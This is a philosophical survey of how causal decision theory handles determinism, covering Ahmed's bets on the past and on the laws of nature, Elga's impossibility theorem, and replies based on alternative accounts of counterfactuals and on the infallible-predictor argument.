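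Solomon, in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*, supports Ahmed's claim that the reasoning for two-boxing also justifies giving some causal probability to act-state pairs that cannot be actual. Solomon sees only unattractive options for the causal decision theorist. She could always assume that her choice is not predetermined, whatever her evidence, or she could give up the reasoning for two-boxing in every Newcomb problem. If she does neither and lets impossible outcomes count, she gets the wrong results in Ahmed's cases.

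Ahmed's reply is therefore convincing against CDT as Gibbard, Harper and Lewis formulated it, but less convincing as a claim about every causal theory. Sandgren and Williamson call this claim the crux of their dispute with Ahmed. They hold that a theory is causal if it ranks acts by their expected causal efficacy, even if it first removes some outcomes. With their selective theory, they try to show that such a theory can work.

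Ahmed uses a tennis analogy to explain what he thinks CDT gets wrong. You are about to bet on the next match between Federer and Nadal on clay, and an oracle tells you that Federer will win 95% of their future matches but Nadal will win all of those on clay. You should bet on Nadal, because only the matches on clay are relevant. Ahmed thinks CDT makes the same mistake as someone who bets on Federer. It compares Alice's bets across a neighbourhood of possible worlds, where Bet 1 does better, when she should care only about the actual world, where Bet 2 does better. But the analogy assumes part of what is in dispute. Alice takes only one bet in the actual world, so to compare the two she must also consider a world where she takes the other. Ahmed compares them as EDT does, by asking what the actual world will turn out to be like if she takes each bet, whereas a causal decision theorist asks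 what each bet would bring about.

### Influence over the past

One could also deny that P is outside Alice's influence. On the agency theory of causation, which Peter Menzies and Huw Price defended, a cause is essentially something an agent could use to control its effect. B depends causally on A if the correlation between them would persist even if a free agent directly controlled A. The theory implies that some quantum experiments involve backward causation, in which the setting of a detector influences the earlier state of the particles it detects. It also implies that Alice's act influences the state of the world at T. She is then certain that P would be false if she took Bet 1 and true if she took Bet 2, so CDT recommends Bet 2.

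Ahmed doubts that this is still a theory of causation. He thinks that our ordinary concept comes from several needs, such as predicting, explaining and controlling events, and that a theory built on only one of them will distort it. He could accept backward causation in exotic quantum phenomena. But the theory can rescue CDT only if it implies that, under determinism, every human action causes all of its own determining causes, however remote. He admits that it would be dogmatic to rule this out by definition, and anyone who accepts it can read his argument as showing that if CDT is true, everything we do influences the distant past. Few causal decision theorists will want to take up this concession.

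A more modest claim would also change the recommendation. On Dorr's account of counterfactuals, which keeps our laws and varies the microscopic past, P would be false if Alice took Bet 1 and true if she took Bet 2, even though neither act would cause anything at T. Ahmed objects that a theory relying on this kind of dependence does not deserve to be called causal. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz would still prefer such a theory to EDT, but shares some of Ahmed's unease. If P would be true when Alice lowered her hand, but not because she lowered it, nothing good would result from the act, and it is unclear why she should perform it.

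Kment shows that CDT can also recommend a losing bet on Dorr's account. The new example keeps the payoffs but replaces P with the proposition that the laws, whatever they are, combined with the state that the actual world was in yesterday at noon, determine that the agent will not raise her arm. This proposition refers rigidly to the past instead of the laws. On Dorr's account the laws do not vary with what she does, so the proposition would have the same truth value whichever bet she took, and CDT again recommends the one that is sure to lose.

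Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism* gives the general reason for this. An agent controls neither the past nor the laws, but under determinism she cannot hold both fixed while she considers different acts. A theory of counterfactuals has to let one of them vary, and a critic can then design a bet on whichever one it holds fixed. McNamara responds that what varies depends on the context, because the questions that are salient in a situation, such as whether a certain law holds, limit which worlds count as nearest. He thinks CDT goes wrong with Ahmed's bets only because its defenders apply the small-miracle account in every context.

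### Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor

Some readers accept that CDT recommends Bet 1 and see nothing new in this result. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem never errs, two-boxers are certain to get $1,000 and one-boxers $1,000,000. CDT still recommends two-boxing, and its defenders have long accepted this recommendation.

Ahmed's table has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Alice is $11 better off if P is true, whichever bet she takes, just as the agent in Newcomb's problem is $1,000,000 better off if the predictor forecast one-boxing, whichever choice the agent makes. Bet 1 leaves Alice $9 better off than Bet 2 whether or not P is true, just as two-boxing gets the agent an extra $1,000 whatever the predictor forecast.

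Ahmed answers first that people react differently to the two cases. Many thoughtful people endorse two-boxing even with a perfect predictor, but everyone he showed the bets to, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred Bet 2. That included causal decision theorists, who insisted that their theory did not really recommend Bet 1. He adds that a perfect predictor is easy to dismiss as science fiction, since only a "space cadet", in Richard Jeffrey's phrase, would believe that such a being had forecast his choice and rewarded him for it. But soft determinists are ordinary people, he says, and CDT ought to give them good advice.

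The second reply is stronger because it blocks an easy way of ignoring the perfect predictor, but it shows only that Alice's beliefs are ordinary. Her stake in the state of the world in 10 million BC is about as strange as anything in Newcomb's problem. The informal survey shows that the bets feel different, but that might be because of how Ahmed presents them.

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga presents a case with the same structure but no bet. An agent has evidence for a deterministic theory D. She greatly prefers that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900 be one that, together with D, entails that she raises her hand now. She also slightly prefers not to raise it. She cannot influence the world of 1900, and whatever it was like, she does better by keeping her hand down. Elga points out that the argument from causal dominance applies here exactly as it does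 in Newcomb's problem, so anyone who finds it compelling there is under pressure to accept it here too.

Weirich (2015), reviewing Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, sets out how a causal decision theorist can defend Bet 1 directly. Taking Bet 1 is evidence that P is false and that Alice will lose $1, but given that P is false, she would lose even more with Bet 2. Causal decision theorists defend two-boxing with a perfect predictor in the same way, since one-boxing still means giving up a sure $1,000.

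Schwarz shares the causal decision theorist's intuition, though not strongly. He considers a version in which the agent wants the world 10,000 years ago to have been in a state that, under a particular system of laws, leads to her lowering her hand. She also likes raising her hand. To Schwarz this looks like Newcomb's problem. The fact about the past is in effect a prediction that she will lower her hand. It would be good news, but she can't control it, only whether she enjoys raising her hand, so she should raise it.

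Schwarz suspects that Ahmed's wording leads people to the opposite view. In the loose version, P is the proposition that the past causes Alice to take Bet 2, which implies that she takes it. She can then make P false by taking Bet 1, and CDT itself recommends Bet 2. The article's stricter version refers to "the actual world", but this does not remove the ambiguity. Schwarz imagines a bet on the proposition that everything is as it actually is. The bet sounds impossible to lose. Yet if you had bet against the proposition, your bet, at least, would have differed from your actual one, so on a rigid reading of "actually" you would have won. People naturally take the bet to be about whichever world turns out to be actual, but the calculation for CDT uses the rigid reading. People who hear Ahmed's case may switch readings in the same way without noticing.

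Another difficulty is that the bookmaker might settle the bets by watching whether Alice raises or lowers her hand. Her winnings would then depend on what she does now, not on the state of the world at T, and CDT would agree that she should lower her hand. According to Schwarz, Ahmed addresses this late in both the article and the book, and suggests replacing the bet with a direct preference about the past. Schwarz finds raising the hand the better choice in that version.

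These points weaken Ahmed's survey as evidence for the normative premise, since people who chose Bet 2 may have been imagining a bet that CDT also recommends. They weaken the argument from sure loss less. The loose and strict readings of P agree about the actual world, and as long as the bookmaker pays out on P, everyone who takes Bet 1 loses a dollar. But someone with Schwarz's intuition can reply that two-boxers also know in advance that they will do worse than one-boxers if the predictor is perfect. For such a person, the case does not refute CDT, but it does show that anyone who endorses two-boxing for the usual reason, even with a perfect predictor, is also committed to Bet 1 if they believe in determinism and care about the right proposition.

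The commitment is harder to defend than two-boxing with an ordinary predictor. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, some people take one box and find it empty, so a two-boxer who says she would have done worse by one-boxing describes something that does happen. But when Alice loses her dollar and says she would have lost ten with Bet 2, she describes an outcome that her laws and her past rule out. In a similar case, Sandgren and Williamson challenge "die-hard causalists" to explain why it is not wishful to take a bet that can pay off only if the laws fail. Weirich's defence partly answers this challenge, since Alice need not hope to win the $10, but the larger loss she says she is avoiding would also break the laws.

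Schwarz thinks the serious challenge to CDT comes from Ahmed's companion case, in which an agent who wants to tell the truth must affirm or deny a deterministic theory for which she has strong evidence. He agrees with Ahmed that she should affirm it.

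## Betting on the laws of nature

Ahmed's 2013 paper *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* presents the companion case. In the version used here, a physicist has strong evidence for D, the proposition that certain deterministic regularities, such as those of Newtonian mechanics, are laws of nature without exceptions. She must either affirm D by raising her hand or deny it by keeping her hand down. She cares only about answering correctly and is certain that she cannot influence whether D is true.

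| | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm D | 1 | 0 |
| Deny D | 0 | 1 |

If her credence in D is 0.9, it seems obvious that she should affirm D, whatever decision theory one prefers. Ahmed argues that CDT instead favours denying D, and so violates the principles that motivated it. He thinks this objection applies to every existing form of CDT, and that CDT can avoid it only through a change that makes free choice incompatible with determinism.

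### How CDT comes to favour denial

The table seems to support the right answer, since Lewis's formula gives affirming a value of 0.9 and denying a value of 0.1 if D and its negation are the dependency hypotheses. But Williamson and Sandgren (2021) point out in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* that Gibbard and Harper's formula gives a different result, although the two formulas should agree. Gibbard and Harper's formula uses, for each act, the physicist's credence that she would speak truly if she performed it. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, whether she would speak truly depends on what she actually does as well as on whether D is true.

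Suppose that D is true and she affirms it, so she speaks truly. The past and D together determined that she would raise her hand. The nearest world where she keeps it down therefore has the same past until shortly before her choice, when a small miracle occurs. Because the miracle violates D, D is false in that world and her denial would be true. So she would speak truly whichever act she performed.

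Now suppose that D is true and she falsely denies it. As before, the nearest world where she raises her hand contains a miracle, which makes D false there, so her affirmation would be false too.

Finally, suppose that D is false. It would almost certainly still be false if she acted differently, so a denial would be true and an affirmation false. The exceptions are odd worlds in which the two acts tie, such as one where the only violation of D is the event that leads her to affirm it.

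So affirming would never do better than denying. Suppose, for example, that her credence that she will affirm D is 0.8, independent of whether D is true, and that she ignores the odd worlds.

| What is actually the case | Credence | Result if she affirmed D | Result if she denied D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is true and she affirms it | 0.72 | 1 | 1 |
| D is true and she denies it | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| D is false | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |

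U(affirm) = 0.72

U(deny) = 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82

The expected value of denying D is higher than that of affirming it by 0.1, which is her credence that D is false. More evidence for D would narrow the gap but never reverse it. Deliberating until she reaches equilibrium doesn't help either. If she becomes certain that she will deny D, the values fall to 0 for affirming and 0.1 for denying, and if she becomes certain that she will affirm it, they rise to 0.9 and 1. CDT therefore leads her to deny a theory that she is 90% confident is true.

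In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz imagines how such an agent would defend herself to a colleague who gave the opposite answer. She would have to say that she also believes D, but that D would have been false if she had affirmed it, so she could not have spoken truly. She could add that the colleague should be grateful to her, because if she had affirmed D, the colleague's affirmation would have been false too.

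### The contrast with a bet on the past

In Ahmed's other case, Alice's problem arises because CDT holds fixed a fact that settles her choice, whereas the physicist's problem arises because CDT doesn't hold the laws fixed. The physicist has no more influence over the laws than over the past, but Lewis's counterfactuals let the laws vary with her choice. She also can't infer her choice from D, because she doesn't know the exact state of the world from which D would predict it. For all she knows, any of the four cells in her table could be actual, so a theory that only excluded pairs that would break the laws would exclude none of them.

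The two cases also differ in how a causal decision theorist can defend the unpopular choice. Alice can say that Bet 1 pays more whether P is true or false. The physicist can't say the same about denial and D, since affirming does better if D is true. She can construct a dominance argument only by turning to a stranger proposition. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. Schwarz gives an argument of this kind in his commentary on Ahmed's book:

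- If H is true and she keeps her hand down, D must be false, so her denial is certain to be true. An affirmation would only be likely to be true.
- If H is false and she raises her hand, D must again be false, so her affirmation is certain to be false. A denial would have at least a small chance of being true.

She cannot influence H, and denying D has better prospects whether or not H is true. This argument requires only that she hold the past fixed when she compares her acts, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem, so it needs no theory of miracles. A causal decision theorist who wants her to affirm D has to explain why the same reasoning fails here.

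### Elga's theorem

One might hope that some better version of CDT would recommend affirming D and still recommend two-boxing whenever causal dominance supports it. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* contains a proof that this is impossible for a very wide class of theories, which Elga calls suppositional. A suppositional theory evaluates an act by supposing that the agent performs it and then averaging the values of the possible worlds by their probability on that supposition. In symbols,

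U(A) = Σ C_A(w) × v(w)

where v(w) is the value of world w and C_A is the result of starting with the agent's credences C and supposing A. Elga requires only that C_A obey the laws of probability and give A itself a probability of 1.

EDT belongs to this class because supposing an act in EDT means conditioning on it, so C_A(X) is C(X | A). Gibbard and Harper's theory also belongs, with C_A(X) defined as the agent's credence that X would be true if she did A. Lewis's theory belongs too, as long as the method for determining what to suppose is the same for every decision. The class also includes any theory of this form that nobody has thought of yet.

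The theorem concerns two decisions with the same acts and the same initial credences. One is the physicist's choice about D. The other is the case about the state of the world in 1900, which Elga calls "Newcomb on the past". If the truth of H is worth M to the agent and keeping her hand down is worth T, both positive, the values are:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | M | 0 |
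| Keep hand down | M + T | T |

With M as a million and T as a thousand, this is the table for Newcomb's problem. Keeping her hand down corresponds to two-boxing. Elga shows that the following three claims cannot all be true:

1. In the first problem, she should raise her hand and so affirm D.
2. In the second problem, she should keep her hand down, whatever positive values M and T have.
3. Some suppositional theory gives both of these verdicts.

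The proof depends on two impossible combinations. If H and D are both true, she raises her hand, so she can't keep it down. If D is true and H is false, D and the state of the world in 1900 entail that she keeps it down, so she can't raise it. These combinations have probability 0 on any supposition. Letters stand for the other probabilities:

| | H true, D true | H true, D false | H false, D false | H false, D true |
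|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing that she raises her hand | a | b | c | 0 |
| Supposing that she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

In the first problem, raising her hand succeeds only where D is true, which has probability a. Keeping it down succeeds only where D is false, which has probability d + e. Claim 1 therefore requires

a > d + e

In the second problem, raising her hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. Claim 2 requires the second quantity to be larger, so a + b − d must be less than T/M. This has to hold however small T is compared with M, which is possible only if

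a + b ≤ d

Since b cannot be negative, a is at most d. But the first inequality requires a to be greater than d + e, and e cannot be negative either, so the two requirements contradict each other.

The theory can recommend keeping her hand down for even a tiny reward only if it assigns H at least as high a probability when she keeps it down as when she raises it. Whenever H is true and she keeps her hand down, D is false, so a denial is correct. An affirmation is correct only if H and D are both true. A denial is therefore at least as likely to be correct as an affirmation.

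Elga also shows that if the agent's credence in D is above one half, no method of supposition can leave her credences in both H and D unchanged. On the supposition that she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is true, so H must be at least as probable as D. On the supposition that she keeps it down, D can be true only if H is false, so the negation of H must be at least as probable as D. If her credences stayed the same under both suppositions, H and its negation would each have a probability above one half, which is impossible. Schwarz is tempted to conclude that the required suppositions are undefined, and that there is no fact about what the agent should do in either problem.

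Each of the three claims has critics. Someone who thinks that laws merely summarise what happens might reject claim 1 on the grounds that the physicist influences the laws. EDT conflicts with claim 2, as do some theories that exclude act-state pairs. Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which is not suppositional, is compatible with claims 1 and 2, but it faces a proposed counterexample. Elga finds all three claims attractive and does not choose which to give up.

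### Fusco's reply

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco accepts the algebra but rejects the assumption that the agent must evaluate her acts with the same credences in both problems. The agent may start with the same credences, but when she learns what the prizes are, she may change her mind about what she will do, and this can change her credence in the states that her acts indicate.

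Fusco's example is a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. She starts with credence 0.75 that she will stay. A very reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it predicted she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it predicted she would leave. Staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50, and leaving is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. She therefore becomes more confident that she will stay, which makes staying look even better. In a second problem, a predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it predicted she would stay, and another $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever it predicted. Leaving is better by $5 whatever she believes, so she becomes confident that she will leave.

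The woman starts both problems with the same credences and ends them with different ones. No single set of credences supports both of her choices, but she has done nothing inconsistent. Fusco thinks Elga's agent can do the same. In the first problem, the agent can become confident that she will raise her hand, and so confident of H. In the second, she can become confident that she will keep it down, and so doubt H.

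Elga could respond by making the agent face both problems at once. Fusco points out that the prizes would then add up, so the combined problem may no longer resemble Newcomb's. Suppose that speaking truly is worth $2,000 and keeping her hand down is worth $1,000. If D is true, the agent earns $1,000 more by raising her hand than by keeping it down. Keeping it down would dominate only if its reward exceeded the prize for speaking truly. Otherwise, a two-boxer isn't already committed to a view about what the agent should do.

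Fusco is right that the proof needs a shared set of credences, but the reply does not answer Ahmed's original argument about the physicist. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, denying D is worth 0.1 more than affirming it, however confident the physicist is about what she will do. Affirming D therefore fails Fusco's own test, which is whether an act is at least as good as the alternatives once the agent is nearly certain that she will perform it. When the physicist is nearly certain that she will affirm D, affirming is worth 0.9 and denying is worth 1.

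The difficulty goes beyond Lewis's account. Fusco accepts the two zeros in Elga's table, and also that supposing an act should not change the agent's credence in anything she is sure she cannot influence. H is beyond the agent's influence, so a + b and d must both equal her credence in H. Therefore a is never more than d, and affirming is never better than denying at any stage of her deliberation. Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise, but the verdict on the physicist's choice depends on the answer.

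### Changing which worlds are nearest

Several philosophers trace the problem to Lewis's small miracles and try to replace them while changing little else in CDT. They change what the agent holds fixed when she considers an act she may not perform, but they don't exclude any act-state pairs. Every proposal below recommends affirming D, but only some recommend that Alice take Bet 2, the winning bet.

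| Account of counterfactuals | What the agent holds fixed | Physicist's choice | Alice's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small miracles | The past | Deny D | Bet 1 |
| Altered past | The laws | Affirm D | Bet 2 |
| Impossible worlds | The past and the laws together | Affirm D | Bet 1 |
| Rigid designators | The past, and which laws the actual world has | Affirm D | Bet 1 |
| Causal models | The past and the laws, but never in one model | Affirm D | Bet 1 |
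| Context-dependent similarity | The answer to whichever question is salient | Affirm D | Bet 2 |

### An altered past

*Against Counterfactual Miracles* (Dorr 2016) argues for letting the past vary instead of the laws. In one example, Frank is a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a law that is true and deterministic. He is debating Nancy, who wrongly thinks the law has isolated exceptions. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, a miracle would have occurred, so Nancy would have been right and Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake. Surely a glass of water would not have had that consequence.

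On Dorr's account, the microscopic past would have been different instead, and Frank would still have been right. The account also makes the truth of D independent of what the physicist does, so affirming is worth 0.9 and denying 0.1. It recommends the winning bet to Alice. In Elga's second problem it recommends raising her hand, so Dorr's version of CDT is incompatible with claim 2.

Its main drawback is that the problem also arises for propositions about the past. Williamson and Sandgren describe a scientist who is certain of determinism and has excellent evidence that the universe was once in a particular exact state. She must affirm or deny that it was. Suppose she affirms it and is right. On Dorr's account, if she had denied it, the microscopic past would have been different, so the universe would not have been in that state and her denial would have been true. The rest of the argument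 is the same as for D, and CDT permits her to deny something she is almost certain of.

Dorr thinks it does little harm to say that microscopic facts about the past would have been different, because hardly anyone tries to discover the exact arrangement of atoms at some past time, whereas people spend their lives trying to discover the laws. Williamson and Sandgren reply that this may excuse an odd remark but cannot make it rational to bet against strong evidence. They add that causal decision theorists can hardly call the case far-fetched when they rely so heavily on Newcomb's problem. The reply defeats the claim that Dorr's account solves the general problem. Still, his version of CDT would go wrong less often than Lewis's, because scientists state opinions about the laws but almost never about the complete state of the universe.

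Ahmed's complaint that such a theory does not deserve to be called causal is less serious. Gallow reviews the theories that philosophers have defended under the name of CDT and finds that all except Skyrms's are explicitly about counterfactuals. Skyrms accepts a reformulation of his theory in those terms.

### Impossible worlds and rigid designators

Williamson and Sandgren want to hold the laws fixed without altering the past. They argue that D and its negation are the right dependency hypotheses after all, because everyone agrees that the physicist cannot influence the laws and that their truth settles whether each statement would be correct. They offer two ways to justify this.

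The first uses impossible worlds, which philosophers use to describe situations that could not obtain. Daniel Nolan had already argued that ordinary counterfactuals need them. Suppose nobody drops a certain cup in a deterministic world. It sounds wrong to say that the laws would have been different if someone had dropped it, and equally wrong to say that the early universe would have been different. No possible world combines the same laws, the same past and a dropped cup, but an impossible world can.

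On this view, the nearest world where the physicist denies D has our past and our laws, even though together they entail that she affirms D. If D is true in our world, it is also true in that one, and her denial there is false. Her affirmation would be true exactly when D is true, so CDT gives affirming a value of 0.9.

The proposal needs a limit on how much impossibility to allow. In Nolan's example, a world where Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle is far more like ours than a world where every proposition is true. Williamson and Sandgren adopt a rule that, other things being equal, extra contradictions make a world more remote. Without such a rule, the nearest world where the physicist does not affirm D might be one where she both affirms it and does not, because that world would match ours in one more respect. She would still speak truly in that world.

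Schwarz suggested a similar repair in 2014 but was uneasy about the outcomes it produces. If the past, the laws and the denial all hold in a world, it follows that she both denied D and did not, and it is unclear how much an agent should value a contradictory outcome. Williamson and Sandgren evaluate an impossible world by the outcome that holds there, such as speaking falsely, and accept that the facts in that world may entail things that are not true in it. This works well enough when the agent cares about one simple result, but it offers less guidance to someone who cares about the whole course of events. The proposal also escapes Elga's theorem by using impossible worlds, because an ordinary probability function has to give contradictions a probability of 0.

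The second repair keeps possible worlds but reinterprets the physicist's statement. When scientists debate the laws, they mean the laws of this world, not of whatever world would exist if they acted differently. So her statement is about whether the actual world, rigidly designated, obeys D. If it does, then in the nearest world where she denies D, a miracle occurs, but it is still true there that the actual world obeys D, so her denial would be false.

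A critic can stipulate that the bet is not about the actual world in this rigid sense. Williamson and Sandgren answer that the stipulated version is not a genuine decision, because the true dependency hypothesis would then depend on the act. Their slogan is that "you can't make a difference to how you can make a difference". They also doubt that anyone has a firm intuition about a bet on the laws of whatever world the bettor would end up in. Their answer is consistent, but it leaves CDT with no advice in a case where Ahmed thinks good advice is easy to give. The rigid reading also raises a technical problem, because a rigid claim about the actual world is true in every possible world or in none, and some theories of probability allow only credences of 1 or 0 in such a claim.

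Neither repair helps Alice, because both make P independent of what she does, so Bet 1 still dominates. The rigid reading also creates a new case of the same kind. Williamson and Sandgren imagine a bet that costs the agent $10 if she actually takes it and pays $100 if she actually does not, while declining is worth nothing. Nobody could win this bet, but CDT values taking it at 100 − 110q, where q is the agent's credence that she will take it. This value is positive whenever q is below 10/11.

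The physicist can face the same difficulty. Suppose she learns from a friend that D, if true, determines that she will deny it. She now knows that she cannot truly affirm D, but her credence in D has not changed, and law-abiding CDT still recommends affirming it. Williamson and Sandgren accept that these are counterexamples to CDT in its standard form. Their response to Ahmed therefore combines their solution to the physicist's original problem with selective causal decision theory (SDT), which excludes act-state pairs that would break the laws.

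### Counterfactuals from causal models

Gallow also wants it to be true that if the agent had chosen differently, the past would have been the same, and true that no miracle would have occurred. He uses his own pair of bets to show what goes wrong if either claim is false. The agent is certain that determinism is true and that there are no miracles. Bet *a* pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing otherwise. Bet *b* pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. On Lewis's account, someone who takes *a* and gets $10 would have got $11 from *b*, and someone who takes *b* and gets $1 would have got nothing from *a*. CDT therefore recommends *b*, at a cost of $9.

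In the second decision, the payoffs depend on whether the universe began in a particular state, and the agent already knows that it did. Dorr's account leads to the same mistake here. Gallow wants CDT to recommend *a* in both decisions.

He derives counterfactuals from causal models. A model contains variables, such as which bet the agent takes, whether there is a miracle and how much she wins, and equations that describe how some variables influence others. To find out what would have happened if she had taken the other bet, one changes the bet variable, leaves alone everything it does not influence, and recalculates the rest. Her choice does not influence whether there is a miracle, so in this model there would still have been no miracle. A second model has a variable for the initial state of the universe instead of the miracle, and in that model the initial state would have been the same.

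No correct model contains her choice, the miracle and the initial state together. Gallow requires every combination of values in a model to be possible, and she could not choose differently with the same initial state and no miracle. He has an independent reason for this restriction, which is meant to exclude overlapping variables. Suppose a die lands on 5. A model with one variable for whether it landed high and another for whether it landed odd might imply that if it had not landed high, it would still have landed odd, which seems false.

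The physicist's choice about D is like the bet on a miracle, so she should affirm D for the same reason. In Elga's second problem, H stays fixed and she should keep her hand down. Gallow's counterfactuals can support both verdicts because they do not amount to a suppositional theory. They can imply that D would still have been true, and that H would still have been true, without implying that D and H would both have been true. This gives up the standard semantic principle that whatever follows necessarily from the consequences of a supposition is also a consequence of it.

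A drawback of Gallow's theory is that it does not settle whether, if the agent had chosen differently, either the initial state would have been different or there would have been a miracle. Schwarz gives a case that illustrates this gap. Suppose that the physicist has strong independent evidence for both D and H, and must raise her hand to affirm their conjunction or keep it down to deny it. The conjunction entails that she raises her hand, so no correct model can treat it and her act as separate variables. Schwarz thinks she should affirm the conjunction. Every suppositional theory, including EDT, permits her to deny it, because keeping her hand down logically guarantees that the conjunction is false and her denial true.

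These counterfactuals do not lead Alice to the winning bet either. In Gallow's own bet on the past, the agent already knows the initial state, so holding it fixed leads her to bet on what she knows. Alice does not know whether P is true, and P determines which bet she takes. If she holds P fixed, Bet 1 still dominates.

### Counterfactuals that depend on context

McNamara keeps standard possible worlds but denies that a single standard of similarity applies in every decision. An example that Lewis took from W. V. Quine supports this. It can sound right to say that Caesar would have used nuclear weapons if he had fought in Korea, or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether the speakers have in mind modern armies or Caesar's own.

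McNamara represents what matters in a context by a question whose possible answers divide up the worlds. The question must have the same answer in the nearest world where the agent acts differently as in the world where she starts. Her acts must not influence the answer, and every answer must be compatible with every act. In the physicist's decision, the question is whether D is true. D therefore has the same truth value in the nearest worlds as in ours, and affirming is worth 0.9. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box, so the agent should take both boxes.

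Alice's decision raises the questions of whether P is true, as in Ahmed's table, and whether the laws hold. If the laws hold, Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 wins $1. She cannot hold the answers to both questions fixed, because together they would rule out one of her acts. McNamara's solution constrains similarity only by a question coarse enough to be compatible with both questions. Here the only such question is the trivial one, which has the same answer in every world, so every ranking of worlds by similarity is admissible.

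McNamara must then say how confident Alice should be in a counterfactual when so many rankings are admissible. His method works like drawing worlds from an urn without replacement, where the chance of drawing each world reflects her credence in it. The order of the draws ranks the worlds by nearness, so the nearest world where she takes Bet 1 is the first such world drawn. The probability that she loses $1 in that world equals her credence that she loses $1 given that she takes Bet 1, which is close to 1. In general, when every ranking is admissible, CDT uses the same credences as EDT. Bet 2 is therefore worth about $1 and Bet 1 about −$1, so McNamara's version of CDT recommends Bet 2.

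This gives the popular answer to both of Ahmed's cases and to Newcomb's problem. It also gives a principled reply to Elga's claim that causal dominance applies to the bet on the past exactly as it does to Newcomb's problem. On McNamara's view, two-boxing dominates on every admissible ranking of the worlds, whereas Bet 1 dominates only on some.

The main drawback is that the rational choice now depends on which questions a decision raises, even if the payoffs and the agent's credences stay the same. If Alice's situation raised only the question about P, the theory would recommend Bet 1. A critic might also ask why Newcomb's problem does not raise the further question of whether the predictor is accurate, since holding that answer fixed would favour one-boxing. McNamara replies that the agent can influence the answer, because she can make the prediction wrong, whereas nobody can influence the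 laws. This distinction is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the difference between a predictor and a law. If a predictor used the true laws to foresee her choice, she could falsify the prediction only if the laws failed or the past had been different.

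## The infallible predictor and the reply that there is no decision

If the laws and the complete state of the world at some past time determine a choice, a predictor who knew both could not be wrong about it. In *Infallible predictors* (1988), Jordan Howard Sobel considered Newcomb's problem with a predictor who cannot err. This condition is stronger than never erring, because a predictor who never errs might still be able to. Sobel argued that an agent who believes in such a predictor cannot consistently think that she has a choice. If Alice is in the same position with Ahmed's two bets on P, her case is not a counterexample to CDT, because a decision theory makes recommendations only where there is a decision to make.

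Suppose the agent thinks that both one-boxing and two-boxing are open to her. The forecast already exists and she cannot change it, so one of these acts would make it false. She is therefore treating a false forecast as possible, although she is certain that it is impossible. Sandgren and Williamson quote Sobel's conclusion that she "cannot consistently so much as even think that both actions are open". She must think that only one is open, though she can't be sure which until she is sure what she will do.

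The argument depends on what "open" means. If an open act must be compatible with both the forecast and the predictor's infallibility, only one act is open. But compatibilists usually mean something weaker, for instance that the agent would perform the act if she decided to. Both acts can be open in that sense, even though she will certainly not perform the one that would falsify the forecast.

Sobel's conclusion is also a problem for the many causal decision theorists who think CDT should recommend two-boxing when the predictor is infallible. If there is no decision, CDT cannot recommend two-boxing in that case, though it still would if the predictor had one chance in a billion of being wrong. Ahmed argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* that it is irrational to think it matters whether the predictor is certain to be right, and that the temptation to think so reflects a well-documented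 cognitive illusion.

### Joyce's version

Joyce gave a more careful form of the reply in 2016, in a review of Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. He wrote that whatever Alice does, "she could not have done otherwise", and so she could not have done better. He added that when a problem is framed so that each state entails a single act, someone who deliberates about it is engaged in "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one", meaning that she is finding out what she will do.

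The reference to framing is meant to stop the argument from applying to ordinary decisions. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can use "rain" and "no rain" as her states. Neither entails what she will do, so she faces a genuine decision even if determinism is true. She would not face one if her states were as detailed as "it rains and the laws determine that I take the umbrella", but she doesn't need such states. Alice needs states that entail her choice, because her winnings depend on P, and P settles which bet she takes.

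According to Kment, Joyce thinks that an agent who is highly confident but not certain of a deterministic theory should assess her options only on the assumption that the theory is false, because she has no real choice if it is true. On that assumption, the past and the laws allow her to take either bet whether or not the proposition she is betting on is true. Bet 1 then pays $9 more in both cases, so Joyce recommends it. Kment finds it unclear how this approach extends to an agent who is certain of determinism, since she has no possibility left on which to base her assessment.

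Kment also has a case in which the treatment gives very bad advice. An agent must bet either on determinism or on indeterminism:

| | Determinism is true | Indeterminism is true |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet on indeterminism | −$1,000,000 | $1 |

If her credence in determinism is 0.99 whichever bet she takes, the bet on determinism is worth $990,000 and the other about −$990,000. But if she may consider only the right-hand column, she should bet on indeterminism to gain a dollar. Joyce could reply that if determinism is true and the bettor loses a million, she could not have done otherwise. That is hardly a reason to bet on indeterminism, since she doesn't know beforehand which bet the past has determined.

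### Credences about one's own choice

Joyce's contrast between choosing and finding out draws on an older dispute about whether a person can predict a choice while she is making it. According to *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a person can form a view of her future either by predicting, based on evidence of what is likely, or by deciding, based on reasons for acting. In one example, neuroscientists who can control a volunteer's thoughts through an implanted chip tell her that they plan to send her for a walk at lunchtime. She can predict the walk without having decided to take it.

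Some philosophers go further and claim that deliberation excludes prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of this claim. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent assigns none of her options a credence of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that she assigns them no credences at all, not even 0.5. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi are the main defenders of the strong thesis.

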